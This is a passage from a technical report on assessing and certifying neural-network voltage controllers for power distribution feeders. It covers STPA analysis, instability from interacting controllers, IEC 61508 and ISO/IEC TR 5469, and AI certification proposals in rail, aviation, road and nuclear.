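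Engineers could run perturbation tests on a feeder, similar to the delay tests that Smith and colleagues specified. But a droop curve has a known formula, so engineers can calculate what should happen between the tested delays. A trained network that behaves well with delays of 100 milliseconds and one second could still behave badly at half a second.

The division into phases does not transfer well to a feeder controller, which runs all year, while a flight has a beginning and an end. Engineers could instead divide the controller's work into conditions such as a sunny midday, an evening peak and the return of power after an outage. These conditions overlap, and the change from one to another may be the most dangerous moment. The measure of success would also have to change, because a feeder has no destination to reach. The tests should record how often the voltage leaves its limits, by how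 much and for how long.

Another difference is that other equipment on a feeder reacts to the inverter, whereas the wind does not react to the drone. If the inverter lowers the voltage, the substation may raise it again. A test against recorded voltages would miss this reaction, so the simulator has to include the other controllers, but utilities often lack an accurate model even of the lines.

The number of tests can also grow quickly. Senczyszyn and colleagues list eight kinds of disturbance. Testing every combination at five levels each would require 390,625 conditions, or about 7.8 million runs at 20 runs per condition. They suggest concentrating on high-risk conditions, but engineers would first have to identify them. They also acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases and problems that do not appear in simulation.

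### Controllers that conflict while each obeys its limits

A feeder can be dangerous even if every inverter on it tests as safe on its own. Suppose two inverters are close together. At each step, each inverter corrects its own voltage by 1.2 times its deviation from 230 volts. Because they share a line, each correction also shifts the other inverter's voltage by 80% as much.

If only one inverter is active, a deviation of 10 volts at its connection becomes −2, then 0.4, and soon disappears. If both are active and both voltages start 10 volts too high, the deviation at each step is multiplied by

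1 − 1.2 × (1 + 0.8) = −1.16

The voltages then go 240, 218, 243, 214, 248, 209, 254. The sixth correction takes the voltage past the upper limit of 253 volts, although each inverter has done only what its designers tested and approved.

In this model, a single inverter is stable with any correction factor below 2. The limit falls to about 1.11 for two inverters and about 0.77 for three that are equally close together. Two inverters with a factor of 1 would therefore be stable until a neighbour installed a third, even though nobody had changed the first two.

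Droop curves can cause the same problem if they are too steep. With a trained controller, the steepness may also be hard to determine and can change with each new version. In Cui and colleagues' simulations of a 33-bus feeder, networks trained without a stability condition did well on the training objective but made the voltages oscillate strongly. When the researchers limited the slopes of all the networks, taking the whole feeder into account, the voltages settled.

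Later work makes such limits more flexible. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) allows less restrictive limits by letting controllers exchange data. In *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026), inverters use only local readings to keep adjusting their own correction factors while in service, within a fixed range that leaves a margin of stability.

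Such limits remove a loss scenario without anyone having to explain every decision the network makes. But the right limit depends on how strongly the inverters affect each other. If the utility rearranges the feeder or customers add inverters, the old limit may no longer be safe. In that case, the people who set it have an outdated process model, and the analysis has to cover that too.

Devices can also overload a feeder by acting at the same time. Suppose 100 homes have 7-kilowatt car chargers and the feeder can supply 400 kilowatts for charging. If every charger's program learns to use the cheapest hour, the chargers could together demand 700 kilowatts without any of them exceeding its own limit. A shared limit or staggered start times would prevent this, but checking each charger separately would not.

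Mobile networks have a similar problem. Open RAN, an approach to building radio networks from interchangeable parts, lets an operator run control apps from different suppliers on the same network. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) used a test network to run one app that maximises data speed and another that saves energy. Alone, the first delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the second used only about 5 of the 50 available blocks of radio capacity. Together, they kept reversing each other's changes. Data speed fell to about half of what the first app achieved alone, and the network used more capacity than it did with the second app alone. Even when apps had similar goals, running them together could reduce users' data speed by 16%.

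These conflicts can also occur between apps that do not learn. A follow-up paper, *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026), uses two apps that add or remove three blocks at a time. The outcome depends heavily on timing. Apps that act equally often can make the network oscillate, but if one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster app's choice applies about 98% of the time.

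The follow-up uses this to predict how two apps will behave together from separate tests of each. It gives each app a weight

w_i = (1/τ_i) / Σ (1/τ_j)

where τ is the time between an app's commands. The prediction is reliable only if neither app's actions change the other's decisions very much. A learned app that reacts to the state of the network could easily break this assumption.

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the O-RAN specifications, distinguishes three types of conflict. They differ in how easily an engineer could find them with STPA.

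| Conflict | Example | Visible in the control structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A coverage app and an energy-saving app both set the same transmit power | Yes, because both commands go to the same setting |
| Indirect | One app switches off a radio while another adjusts its power | Yes, if the diagram shows how the settings affect each other |
| Implicit | Two apps change different settings and the data speed falls for an unknown reason | No, until someone discovers the connection |

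*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) studies the conflict over transmit power and prioritizes keeping the signal strong enough for users. A more dangerous conflict would be one app moving phones to a cell just as another switches that cell off, which could interrupt an emergency call.

Testing the apps together helps, but *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) notes that conflicts may not appear even when several apps run at once. For example, the speed and energy apps may make similar choices when there is little traffic, so they could seem compatible in a test at night.

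### Does STPA need to change?

The argument for leaving STPA unchanged is that it already covers human controllers, whose reasoning nobody can read directly either. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) applies the usual sequence of losses, hazards, control structures and loss scenarios to a system that processes language.

An invented scenario in the International Society of Automation's *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) also supports this view. A grid operator relies on a learned forecast to set the maximum load of a car-charging station. The forecast is wrong, and the station overloads the feeder, which disconnects. The fictional investigators conclude that software checks and real-time grid data would have warned the operator sooner. Engineers could have spotted this missing feedback in an ordinary control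 structure without knowing anything about the forecasting model.

But the comparison with human operators has limits. Engineers can ask an operator what they believed at the time, and already know a lot about how fatigue or a confusing display leads to mistakes. They have no comparable knowledge of a particular neural network.

Outside safeguards do not remove every hazard, because a feeder may depend on the inverters that a safeguard would disconnect. In that case, engineers need to know when the trained network will give a bad command. Standard STPA leaves this question open, with a heading for "flawed control algorithm" but little guidance on what to write under it for a trained network.

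Adding the training process gives engineers specific causes to investigate, and perturbation tests can confirm some of them. This seems worth doing, but the size of the benefit is unknown because neither Hong and colleagues nor Senczyszyn and colleagues had another team apply standard STPA to the same system for comparison. An engineer can finish analysing the control algorithm of a droop curve by working through every segment, but can never say that every cause is on the list for a large network.

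A utility can reduce this problem by choosing a simpler controller. A network with one input and a limited slope leaves far fewer questions unanswered than one with 195 inputs, and may lose little performance. In Cui and colleagues' simulations, networks with limited slopes still had an average cost about 18% lower than the best linear controllers.

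## Can a learned component meet IEC 61508?

IEC 61508 does not ban learned components, but its current edition, from 2010, gives engineers no agreed way to show that a large trained network is safe enough for a safety function. A small network that engineers can check completely could probably pass as ordinary software. For larger networks, a 2024 technical report describes another route, called class II, but sets no pass marks. The committees writing the detailed requirements do not appear to have finished.

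### How the standard treats software

Suppose the feeder's over-voltage relay contains a small program that compares the voltage with a limit of 253 volts. If a programmer typed 263 instead, the relay will miss every over-voltage between those two values. This is a systematic fault, and data on worn contacts can't predict it.

IEC 61508 deals with such faults separately from random hardware failures. The standard has seven parts, and Lundteigen explains that anyone claiming compliance must follow the first four. Part 2 covers hardware and includes the reliability calculation. Part 3 covers software and normally requires no failure rate for it.

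Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets out how developers must work. They specify what the software has to do for safety, then design, write and test it, checking each stage against the one before. Tables list methods for each stage and grade them for each safety integrity level (SIL) as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. Developers who leave out a highly recommended method must justify the omission.

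Test coverage, the share of a program that the tests run, is a good example of this grading. The 2010 edition highly recommends that the tests:

- call every subroutine, from SIL 1
- run every statement, from SIL 2
- take every branch, from SIL 3
- show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, at SIL 4

The standard's term for the resulting confidence is systematic capability. It has the same four grades as a SIL but applies to a single component. A program developed using the methods for SIL 2 can have a systematic capability of 2. This grade is a judgement about how carefully people built the program, not a measured rate of mistakes.

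The approach is reasonable for hand-written software because its methods target the mistakes programmers make. Most of a trained network's behaviour comes from its training data and objective, which these methods barely address.

### What a trained network struggles to show

An annex to Part 3 lists the properties that the methods should give the software. The four that are hardest to achieve with a trained network are a correct specification, freedom from design faults, understandability and predictable behaviour.

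Developers of ordinary software list the requirements, then trace each one to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. In a trained network, the training data and objective replace much of that list, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. Its example is a system that must detect every pedestrian on a road. Nobody can list every form a pedestrian might take, such as a person in a wheelchair.

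A voltage controller is easier to specify. Engineers can require, for example, that it never absorbs reactive power below 215 volts, and they can test that rule directly. But such limits exclude only the worst commands and do not define the right set-point at 240 volts when a cloud is passing and the neighbouring inverters are already absorbing power. Engineers train a network mainly because they cannot write down the right answer for every situation.

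Design faults are also harder to find in a neural network. A program for a droop curve with five segments has about five branches, so five well-chosen tests can cover them all, and one of those tests should reveal a slope with the wrong sign. A neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every reading, typically without any branches. A single test can therefore run all of its code and reach 100% branch coverage, the target for SIL 3, while checking only one voltage. TR 5469 notes that coverage is less expressive for a network than for traditional code.

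Later changes cause a similar problem. A programmer who corrects one module can retest only that module and the ones that depend on it. Retraining can change every parameter in a network at once, so engineers cannot leave any part of the network out of the new tests.

IEC 61508 encourages small modules with few parameters to keep software understandable. TR 5469 suggests limiting the number of neurons, connections or layers instead, but gives no figures. A network with one input, a single layer of ten neurons and one output has 31 adjustable numbers, not many more than a detailed droop curve. A network of the same design with 195 inputs and 64 neurons has 12,609.

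Neural networks do better on one aspect of predictable behaviour, their timing. A fixed network does the same number of calculations for every reading, so engineers can guarantee how quickly it responds. This is harder for an optimiser that repeats its calculation until the answer settles. But the standard also expects engineers to be able to predict what the software will command, and they can't do this when a large network receives combinations of readings they have never tried.

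Much of the software around a neural network is conventional and can meet the standard. TR 5469 goes through the tables in Part 3 row by row and finds most of the methods applicable to AI, but this exercise covers elements that existing standards can already deal with, such as mathematical libraries. It describes coding standards, for example, as very difficult to apply to the trained model itself. It also mentions a certified tool that converts a trained network into a form that runs on the final device. Even a perfect conversion would preserve any bad commands the network produces.

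Some of the row-by-row verdicts in TR 5469 are too general. For example, it rules out stateless design (software that keeps no memory of earlier inputs) for AI, but a network whose only input is the present voltage is stateless.

### Does the 2010 edition ban AI?

Some engineers read the 2010 edition as close to a ban on AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from early 2018, says Part 3 recommends against AI at SIL 2 or above and is neutral at SIL 1.

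Those grades are correct, but their table row has a narrower title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The row is in the software architecture table, just after methods of recovering from errors, such as repeating a failed operation, so it most naturally refers to AI that corrects faults. On the feeder, it would cover a program that detects a drifting voltage sensor and replaces its reading with an estimate from neighbouring sensors, but not a neural network that outputs set-points.

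Even for fault correction, developers can use a method rated "not recommended" if they explain why and the assessor agrees. Part 7 is more positive about AI, and Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". But Part 7 contains only guidance, so developers still have to follow Part 3.

An assessor could still argue that if the committee distrusted AI for correcting faults, it would have distrusted AI even more for making the main safety decision. That is a reasonable inference about the committee's attitude, but the standard doesn't say it. The argument also makes little practical difference, because even without the row, developers of a large network would still lack a full specification, meaningful test coverage and a design they can understand.

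According to TR 5469, the committee is reviewing the row and the next one, on dynamic reconfiguration. TR 5469 puts robots that keep learning while they work under dynamic reconfiguration. It also says that some other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI, but it doesn't name them, so a utility has to check the standards for its own sector too.

### Classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the first detailed attempt by the standards bodies to fill this gap. The certification company Nemko points out that it is guidance with no mandatory requirements. It grades an AI technology by how well engineers can show that it is safe, and separately by how directly the technology affects a safety function.

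The first grading has three classes:

- Class I: existing functional safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: no known methods make up the difference.

One product can contain elements from several classes. The libraries that perform a network's matrix multiplications can be class I, while the trained network that uses them is more likely to be class II or III.

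A trained network can also be class I if engineers can analyse and verify it after training. This should be possible for a voltage controller with one input, because they can plot its output at every tenth of a volt. TR 5469 also mentions extracting what a model has learned and writing it as traditional software. For the one-input controller, the utility would install the plotted curve instead of the network. It would lose almost no performance, because the network only maps one input to one output.

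The second grading has six usage levels. The feeder examples in the table apply the report's definitions to a utility.

| Level | Role of the AI technology | Feeder example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A network decides when to disconnect an inverter |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make decisions automatically | A network warns that the relay's sensor may be drifting |
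| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program proposes the voltage at which the relay trips |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A program helps engineers design a sensor-fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned voltage controller works alongside a conventional relay |
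| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on a separate computer estimates customers' savings |

TR 5469 combines the two gradings in a table that it describes as an example.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus an appropriate set of requirements | No known methods that reduce the risk enough | Not allowed |
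| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

The table's treatment of level C seems stricter than usual practice. It makes a class III voltage controller unacceptable even with a conventional relay alongside it. The utility has to find methods that make the controller class II or prevent it from affecting the relay at all. A conventional voltage controller, by contrast, does not have to comply with Part 3 if the relay provides all the protection that the feeder needs.

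One possible reason for the strictness is that a bad controller can change how often the relay has to act. What is required can also differ between levels, so a class II controller at level C could face lighter requirements than a class II network inside the relay.

At every level except D, training must take place during development. The learned program for Trane's chillers, which received new networks every day and tried uncertain settings at random, would not qualify at level C. Dong and Cui's self-adjusting inverters would not qualify either, despite their stability limits.

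A utility could still retrain its controller offline and release the result as a new version. TR 5469 recommends planning for this from the start, with a protocol that defines which events trigger a change and what the developers must then do. Retraining can affect the whole network, so all the tests have to be repeated, and the time this takes limits how often a utility can release a new version.

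### The feeder controller in three roles

The same trained network can be at level A1, C or D, depending on where the utility installs it.

A network inside the protection is at level A1, where the networks that are easiest to justify as safe tend to be the least useful. There is little reason to use one for over-voltage, because comparing the voltage with a threshold already works. A network would be more useful for detecting a fallen line on dry ground, which ordinary relays can miss. It would look for patterns in many successive measurements, and engineers could not check every possible pattern, so it would be class II at best.

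A network that regulates the voltage while a separate relay provides protection is at level C. If there is one over-voltage a year, a relay that fails on 0.5% of demands misses one about every 200 years. If a new version of the controller caused ten a year, the same relay would miss one about every 20 years. The relay would also no longer be in low-demand operation, so its engineers would have to assess it against an hourly failure target instead.

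In this example, the utility has to demonstrate at level C that the controller does not trigger the relay too often, but it does not have to prove that the controller never gives a bad command. Engineers can test the trigger rate before installation and then check it in service by counting the relay's trips.

But the controller is at level C only if the relay covers every hazard the controller can cause. On a feeder that needs its inverters to prevent under-voltage, the controller is part of the protection and belongs at level A1, even if the utility's diagrams label it an ordinary controller.

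Level D requires the network to be segregated, and its behaviour controlled, well enough that it has no effect on the safety function. TR 5469 gives software examples, such as running the network in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer. A sandbox can stop a faulty network from corrupting the relay's program, but it does not separate the two electrically, because the controller still changes the voltage that the relay measures.

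A voltage controller can therefore reach level D only if none of its possible commands matters for safety. Suppose it controls one inverter that can inject or absorb up to 5 kilovars, on a line with a reactance of 0.1 ohms. From the feeder equation, the largest voltage change it can cause is roughly

X·q / V = 0.1 × 5,000 / 230 ≈ 2.2 volts

If other equipment keeps the voltage between 212 and 248 volts whatever this inverter does, no command can push the voltage below 207 or above 253. The controller could waste energy, but engineers could rule out an over-voltage or under-voltage without understanding its decisions, even if it kept learning in service.

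Ten such inverters running the same network on the same stretch of line could together shift the voltage by about 22 volts. They would no longer be at level D, even though the network has not changed. The usage level describes the installation, so a utility has to review it whenever customers add inverters.

### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 was close to publication in mid-November 2026. The final votes on Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) and on Part 3 closed on 13 November, and a standards catalogue still listed both parts as in development two days later. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one appears.

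The new edition seems to change little for AI. The summary of Part 1 lists a clarified scope that introduces the term "software technology class" and refers readers to external guidance. The summary of Part 3, which covers software, lists new requirements for development tools and for repeating tests after changes, but does not mention AI.

It does mention guidance on "data driven systems", but this seems to mean configurable systems rather than machine learning. The headings in the table of contents of IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 refer to systems with few or many configurable parameters. An example would be a standard relay program for which an engineer enters the voltage limit.

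The 2025 drafts were inconsistent about which classes the standard covers. BSI, the British standards body, published the scopes of Parts 1 and 3 for comment. According to its page on Part 1, the standard applies to class I and, when used with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. Its page on Part 3 lists class I, then "class II and III", and mentions no extra conditions.

Part 3's apparent coverage of class III is probably a drafting error, since by definition there are no known methods for making class III technology safe enough. The sentence in Part 3 is also garbled, and Parts 1 and 3 cite different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. One of the numbers cited in Part 1 belongs to an unrelated term in IEC's draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions. IEC's public summaries of the final text do not settle the question, so engineers will have to check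 the published wording.

The Part 1 draft also allows a SIL for hardware running any class of algorithm, including class III. A supplier could therefore accurately advertise a SIL 3 processor running a network that nobody knows how to assess. The rating would cover failures of the processor but provide no evidence about the network's commands, a difference that a hurried buyer could easily miss.

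ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has three parts, is supposed to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 contains examples.

None of the three parts of TS 22440 appears to be out yet. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If the revised IEC 61508 comes out first and keeps the draft wording, its rules for class II will depend on an unpublished document. TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which standards bodies use when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

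### Can engineers use class II today?

TR 5469 gives engineers a procedure. It divides a learned system into three stages: collecting data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties the system needs, pick methods that can show it has them, and set acceptance criteria. They then combine the results in an overall argument, such as an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use).

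The most relevant example is a warehouse robot that carries materials. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to everything in view. Conventional code turns the distances into a three-dimensional picture and stops the motor if it finds a safety violation. The robot's navigation is isolated from its safety functions, so a bad route cannot disable the stop. The network is part of the protective stop and can trigger it automatically, which puts it at level A1.

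The example lists six properties that the network needs, including robustness to disturbed images and the ability to cope with a warehouse that differs from the training images. TR 5469 works through one property, verifiability, in detail. Engineers have to define what counts as a correct output, measure performance for pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, and decide in advance when testing is complete.

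The example contains no numbers, such as how many people the robot may fail to detect or how many images the engineers have to test. TR 5469 assigns the network to class II because it is possible to identify methods for every property, not because a real robot passed. Class II therefore means that a safety argument looks possible, but the engineers still have to make it and persuade an assessor to accept it.

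Existing standards offer a starting point. According to TR 5469, standards for safety sensors define person detection in measurable terms, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a set tolerance. That definition applies whether the software is hand-written or trained. A voltage controller has similarly clear measures, such as how often and for how long the voltage leaves its limits.

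The biggest gap is that the additional methods are not linked to the four SILs. An annex to TR 5469 sorts them into low, middle and high requirements. For robustness, the low group includes cross-validation, or training on several subsets of the data and testing each time on the rest. The middle group adds training on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. The high group adds calculating how far an input can change before the output becomes wrong. But the annex does not specify whether a SIL 2 function needs the middle group or the high one, whereas the tables in IEC 61508 link methods to SILs for ordinary software.

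Some of the methods are also weaker than they sound. For middle requirements, the annex recommends data that in principle cover every pair of the most relevant risk factors. For a feeder with ten yes-or-no conditions, six well-chosen combinations out of a possible 1,024 cover every pair. Those six could easily miss a hazard that arises only when three conditions occur together, such as strong sun, a line out of service and a late voltage reading. For high requirements, developers can choose to cover every group of three.

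The boundary between classes II and III also depends on judgement, because assessors might disagree about whether a set of methods is sufficient to place a network in class II rather than class III. TR 5469 is not fully consistent about class III. Its table gives no known methods for class III at levels A1 to C, but another passage suggests using statistical evidence to justify such technologies.

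The history of programmable controllers gives some reason for optimism. When they arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they were suitable for safety functions, as Lundteigen describes. These engineers considered software less transparent than wired relays, worried that faults could stay hidden for years and that changes could introduce new ones, and had no accepted methods for developing it. People now raise almost the same objections to trained networks. Engineers worked out suitable methods for software during the 1990s, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998.

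But many of those methods depended on people reading a program and tracing each part to a requirement. Nobody can yet do that for a large neural network, so the same solution may not work for learned components.

For now, class II is useful mainly as a list of issues for a utility and its assessor to work through. They could probably complete it for a fixed network with a handful of inputs, clear output limits and a SIL 1 function. For a large network inside a SIL 2 or SIL 3 function, they would have to invent the pass marks themselves, and another assessor would not have to accept them. A utility that wants to install a learned controller soon has a better chance if it keeps the network small enough for class I or limits the controller's commands so that none can cause harm.

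## What do certification proposals in rail, aviation, road and nuclear ask for?

Aviation regulators have gone furthest towards certifying trained components. Their proposals cover networks that stop learning before installation and, for now, exclude the functions whose failure would be most serious. A draft rail amendment leaves the technical requirements unchanged. The main road and nuclear documents call for a reasoned safety argument from developers and set few numerical limits. The clearest approval of a learned component so far is for a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway.

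### Rail

EN 50716 is the European standard for railway software. Like IEC 61508, it has tables that grade development methods, and one row covers AI and machine learning. In April 2026, the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on AI, with comments due by 26 June. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Railway Applications*, which includes part of the draft, lists the amendment for publication in April 2027.

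The draft adds no technical requirements. The committee considered AI standards too immature to justify looser rules, so it tried to clear up misunderstandings about the existing rules. Much of the new text concerns AI tools that help people develop software, for example by drafting test cases. The draft explains that the table with the AI row is for software that runs on the railway and does not directly apply to such tools. If a cloud-based tool changes over time, its users should record the versions of its models and data so they can reproduce the results later.

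A trained network could also perform a railway function that needs a SIL. In that case, developers would have to write the model's conventional code and the training algorithm to the standard's usual requirements. They would also need extra measures for the training process and its result. The draft lists four problems that neither existing techniques nor those in development can confidently be expected to solve:

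- making sure the training data are complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure people cannot analyse
- checking that the network has learned the correct function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and with models that have no grasp of cause and effect

All four problems are serious for a network that recognises obstacles on a track, but the second is much smaller for a one-input voltage controller, because engineers can check such a controller completely.

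### Aviation

Aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs) to grade how rigorously a system is developed. A DAL is not a failure rate, and neither is systematic capability in IEC 61508. The Air Current, an aviation news service, explains that DAL A applies where an error could be catastrophic and DAL E where it would have no effect on safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also classifies AI by its role. In its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026), Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

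EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, with comments due by 12 August.

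EASA's approach centers on learning assurance, which requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how EASA adds data management, training and testing to the normal development process. EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none in components at DAL A or B. Developers can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

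A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a process standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Engineers must first assess the hazards of the function, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment assigns a level stricter than DAL C or the equivalent grades for air-traffic systems. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) also limits its first issue to supervised learning and rules out learning after installation.

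The committee started work in 2019, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. It aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on how to extend the standard to reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. A voltage controller that learned by imitating an optimiser could fit the standard's first issue, but one trained by reinforcement learning could not, even if its mistakes would be minor.

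The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case and prefers to start with less critical functions. It is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a network and pays too little attention to how the finished network behaves. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the network:

- precision
- behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
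- expected error
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

A utility might find the FAA's approach more practical because it can measure a purchased controller's sensitivity without seeing the manufacturer's training records. But if those records contain no evening with a line out of service, tests of the finished controller will reveal the gap only if someone thinks to include such an evening. The utility should ask for both kinds of evidence.

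### Road, nuclear and assurance cases

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle function is inadequate for a situation even though nothing has failed. Developers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They try to reduce both hazardous groups and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach is well suited to the lane closures that Waymo's cars drove into, because a car can misjudge a closure even when all its sensors are working.

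ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds AI-specific guidance on safety requirements for the AI component, management of its data, testing, and monitoring after release. Manufacturers use it alongside ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that the committee must later revise, turn into a full standard or withdraw.

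UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless lorries. The manufacturer writes an assurance case that includes the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. UL 4600 has no general pass mark for how safe a vehicle must be. The manufacturer also chooses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when an assumption in the assurance case no longer holds. For a voltage controller, an indicator could be the share of readings that arrive more than one second late.

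The British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024. Under these principles, how much scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the system has. The principles are advice for developers and operators and don't license any system. Each regulator decides what evidence is sufficient.

The University of York's AMLAS method, from 2021, is a more detailed guide to building an assurance case for a learned component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, engineers produce evidence to support a specific claim. For example, they might claim that a voltage controller never absorbs reactive power below 215 volts, and support this with a plot or a proof.

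AMLAS was designed for supervised learning. York researchers published an extension for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, in 2025 and demonstrated it on a wheeled vehicle that had to reach a target without colliding. In reinforcement learning, the simulator and the reward determine much of what the controller learns, as a training set does in supervised learning, so the assurance case has to justify them too. For the feeder, engineers would have to show that the simulator includes late voltage readings.

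IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution, is broader. It organises an assurance case around ten "pillars":

- hazard analysis and risk assessment
- specification and architecture
- data
- machine learning
- verification, validation and assurance
- security
- algorithmic behaviour
- human factors
- maintenance and operation
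- legal and ethical considerations

The IET intends this guidance to supplement IEC 61508 and warns that following it may not be enough to comply with the law. The guidance is useful because it also covers information security and human factors, which the first issue of the aviation standard leaves out. On a feeder, for example, an attacker who can change the voltage readings could make even a well-trained controller issue harmful commands.

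| Document | Status in late 2026 | Most critical use |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 amendment | Draft | No change to the existing rules |
| EASA's AI rules | First proposal, awaiting responses to comments | DAL C in initial applications |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | DAL C |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | No separate limit for AI |
| UL 4600 | Published, first edition in 2020 | No limit, but the manufacturer must justify the risk |
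| Joint nuclear principles | Published in 2024 | No fixed limit |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021 | No fixed limit |
| IET guidance | Published in 2024 | Advice only |

A document without a limit isn't necessarily more permissive, because an assessor can still reject an assurance case, and the developer may not know beforehand how much evidence would be enough. The aviation limits at least prevent a developer from spending years on an application that the regulator will not consider.

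The proposals also differ on whether a system may keep learning in service. The aviation proposals exclude this for now. AMLAS assumes that engineers verify a model before they deploy it, so a controller that keeps changing would soon invalidate their evidence. UL 4600 is more permissive, but the manufacturer would have to show that its assurance case remains valid as the product changes.

### Approvals so far

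In December 2025, Brazil's aviation regulator issued special rules for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, when it approved a runway-overrun warning system for an Embraer aircraft (ANAC, 2025). The system monitors the landing and warns the crew if the aircraft may not stop in time.

EASA approved the runway overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms" but not a neural network, so it does not confirm that EASA assessed a learned component. EASA probably did, because Dubois had reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the agency's first AI approvals might be for this type of system.

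The FAA has reached a more limited agreement with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on how Collins could show that a small neural network meets the rules. Collins developed the network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The function is at DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins first gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training, and test results.

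That agreement covers the method of demonstrating compliance and does not certify a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues regard it as evidence that existing processes can work for neural networks, although Cofer works for Collins and has an interest in the project. The technical approach is similar to training a voltage controller to imitate an optimiser.

Both aviation systems provide information to a crew, who still fly the aircraft. They are useful precedents for a grid operator that wants a learned forecast or recommendation, but less useful for a utility that wants a neural network to set thousands of inverters automatically.

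### The feeder controller under EASA's process

Suppose a utility follows EASA's process for a neural-network voltage controller trained on an optimiser's solutions. The controller's inputs are the local voltage, a neighbour's voltage and the solar panels' output. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and a conventional relay still protects against over-voltage.

If the controller changes set-points every few minutes and nobody watches the individual commands, it is closer to Level 3 than Level 2. EASA's first proposed rules would then not cover it, even if each inverter is too small to do much harm. The utility could make it a Level 1 system by having an operator approve every command, but that would be impractical for thousands of inverters. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

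If the utility continues anyway, it has to define the conditions in which the network may operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA's approach depends on this definition but gives developers no further guidance on how to write it. The table shows what the utility might produce, with illustrative figures because the applicant has to choose suitable measures and targets.

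| Evidence | Example for the feeder |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | 200 to 260 volts, readings up to one second old, at most ten inverters, no more than one line out of service |
| Data requirements | Records cover every season and every single-line outage, and engineers check the optimiser's solutions against measured voltages |
| Performance | Voltages stay between 207 and 253 volts in all tests |
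| Sensitivity | A change of one volt changes the command by at most 0.5 kilovars |
| Robustness | The same limits hold with late readings and a sensor error of one volt |
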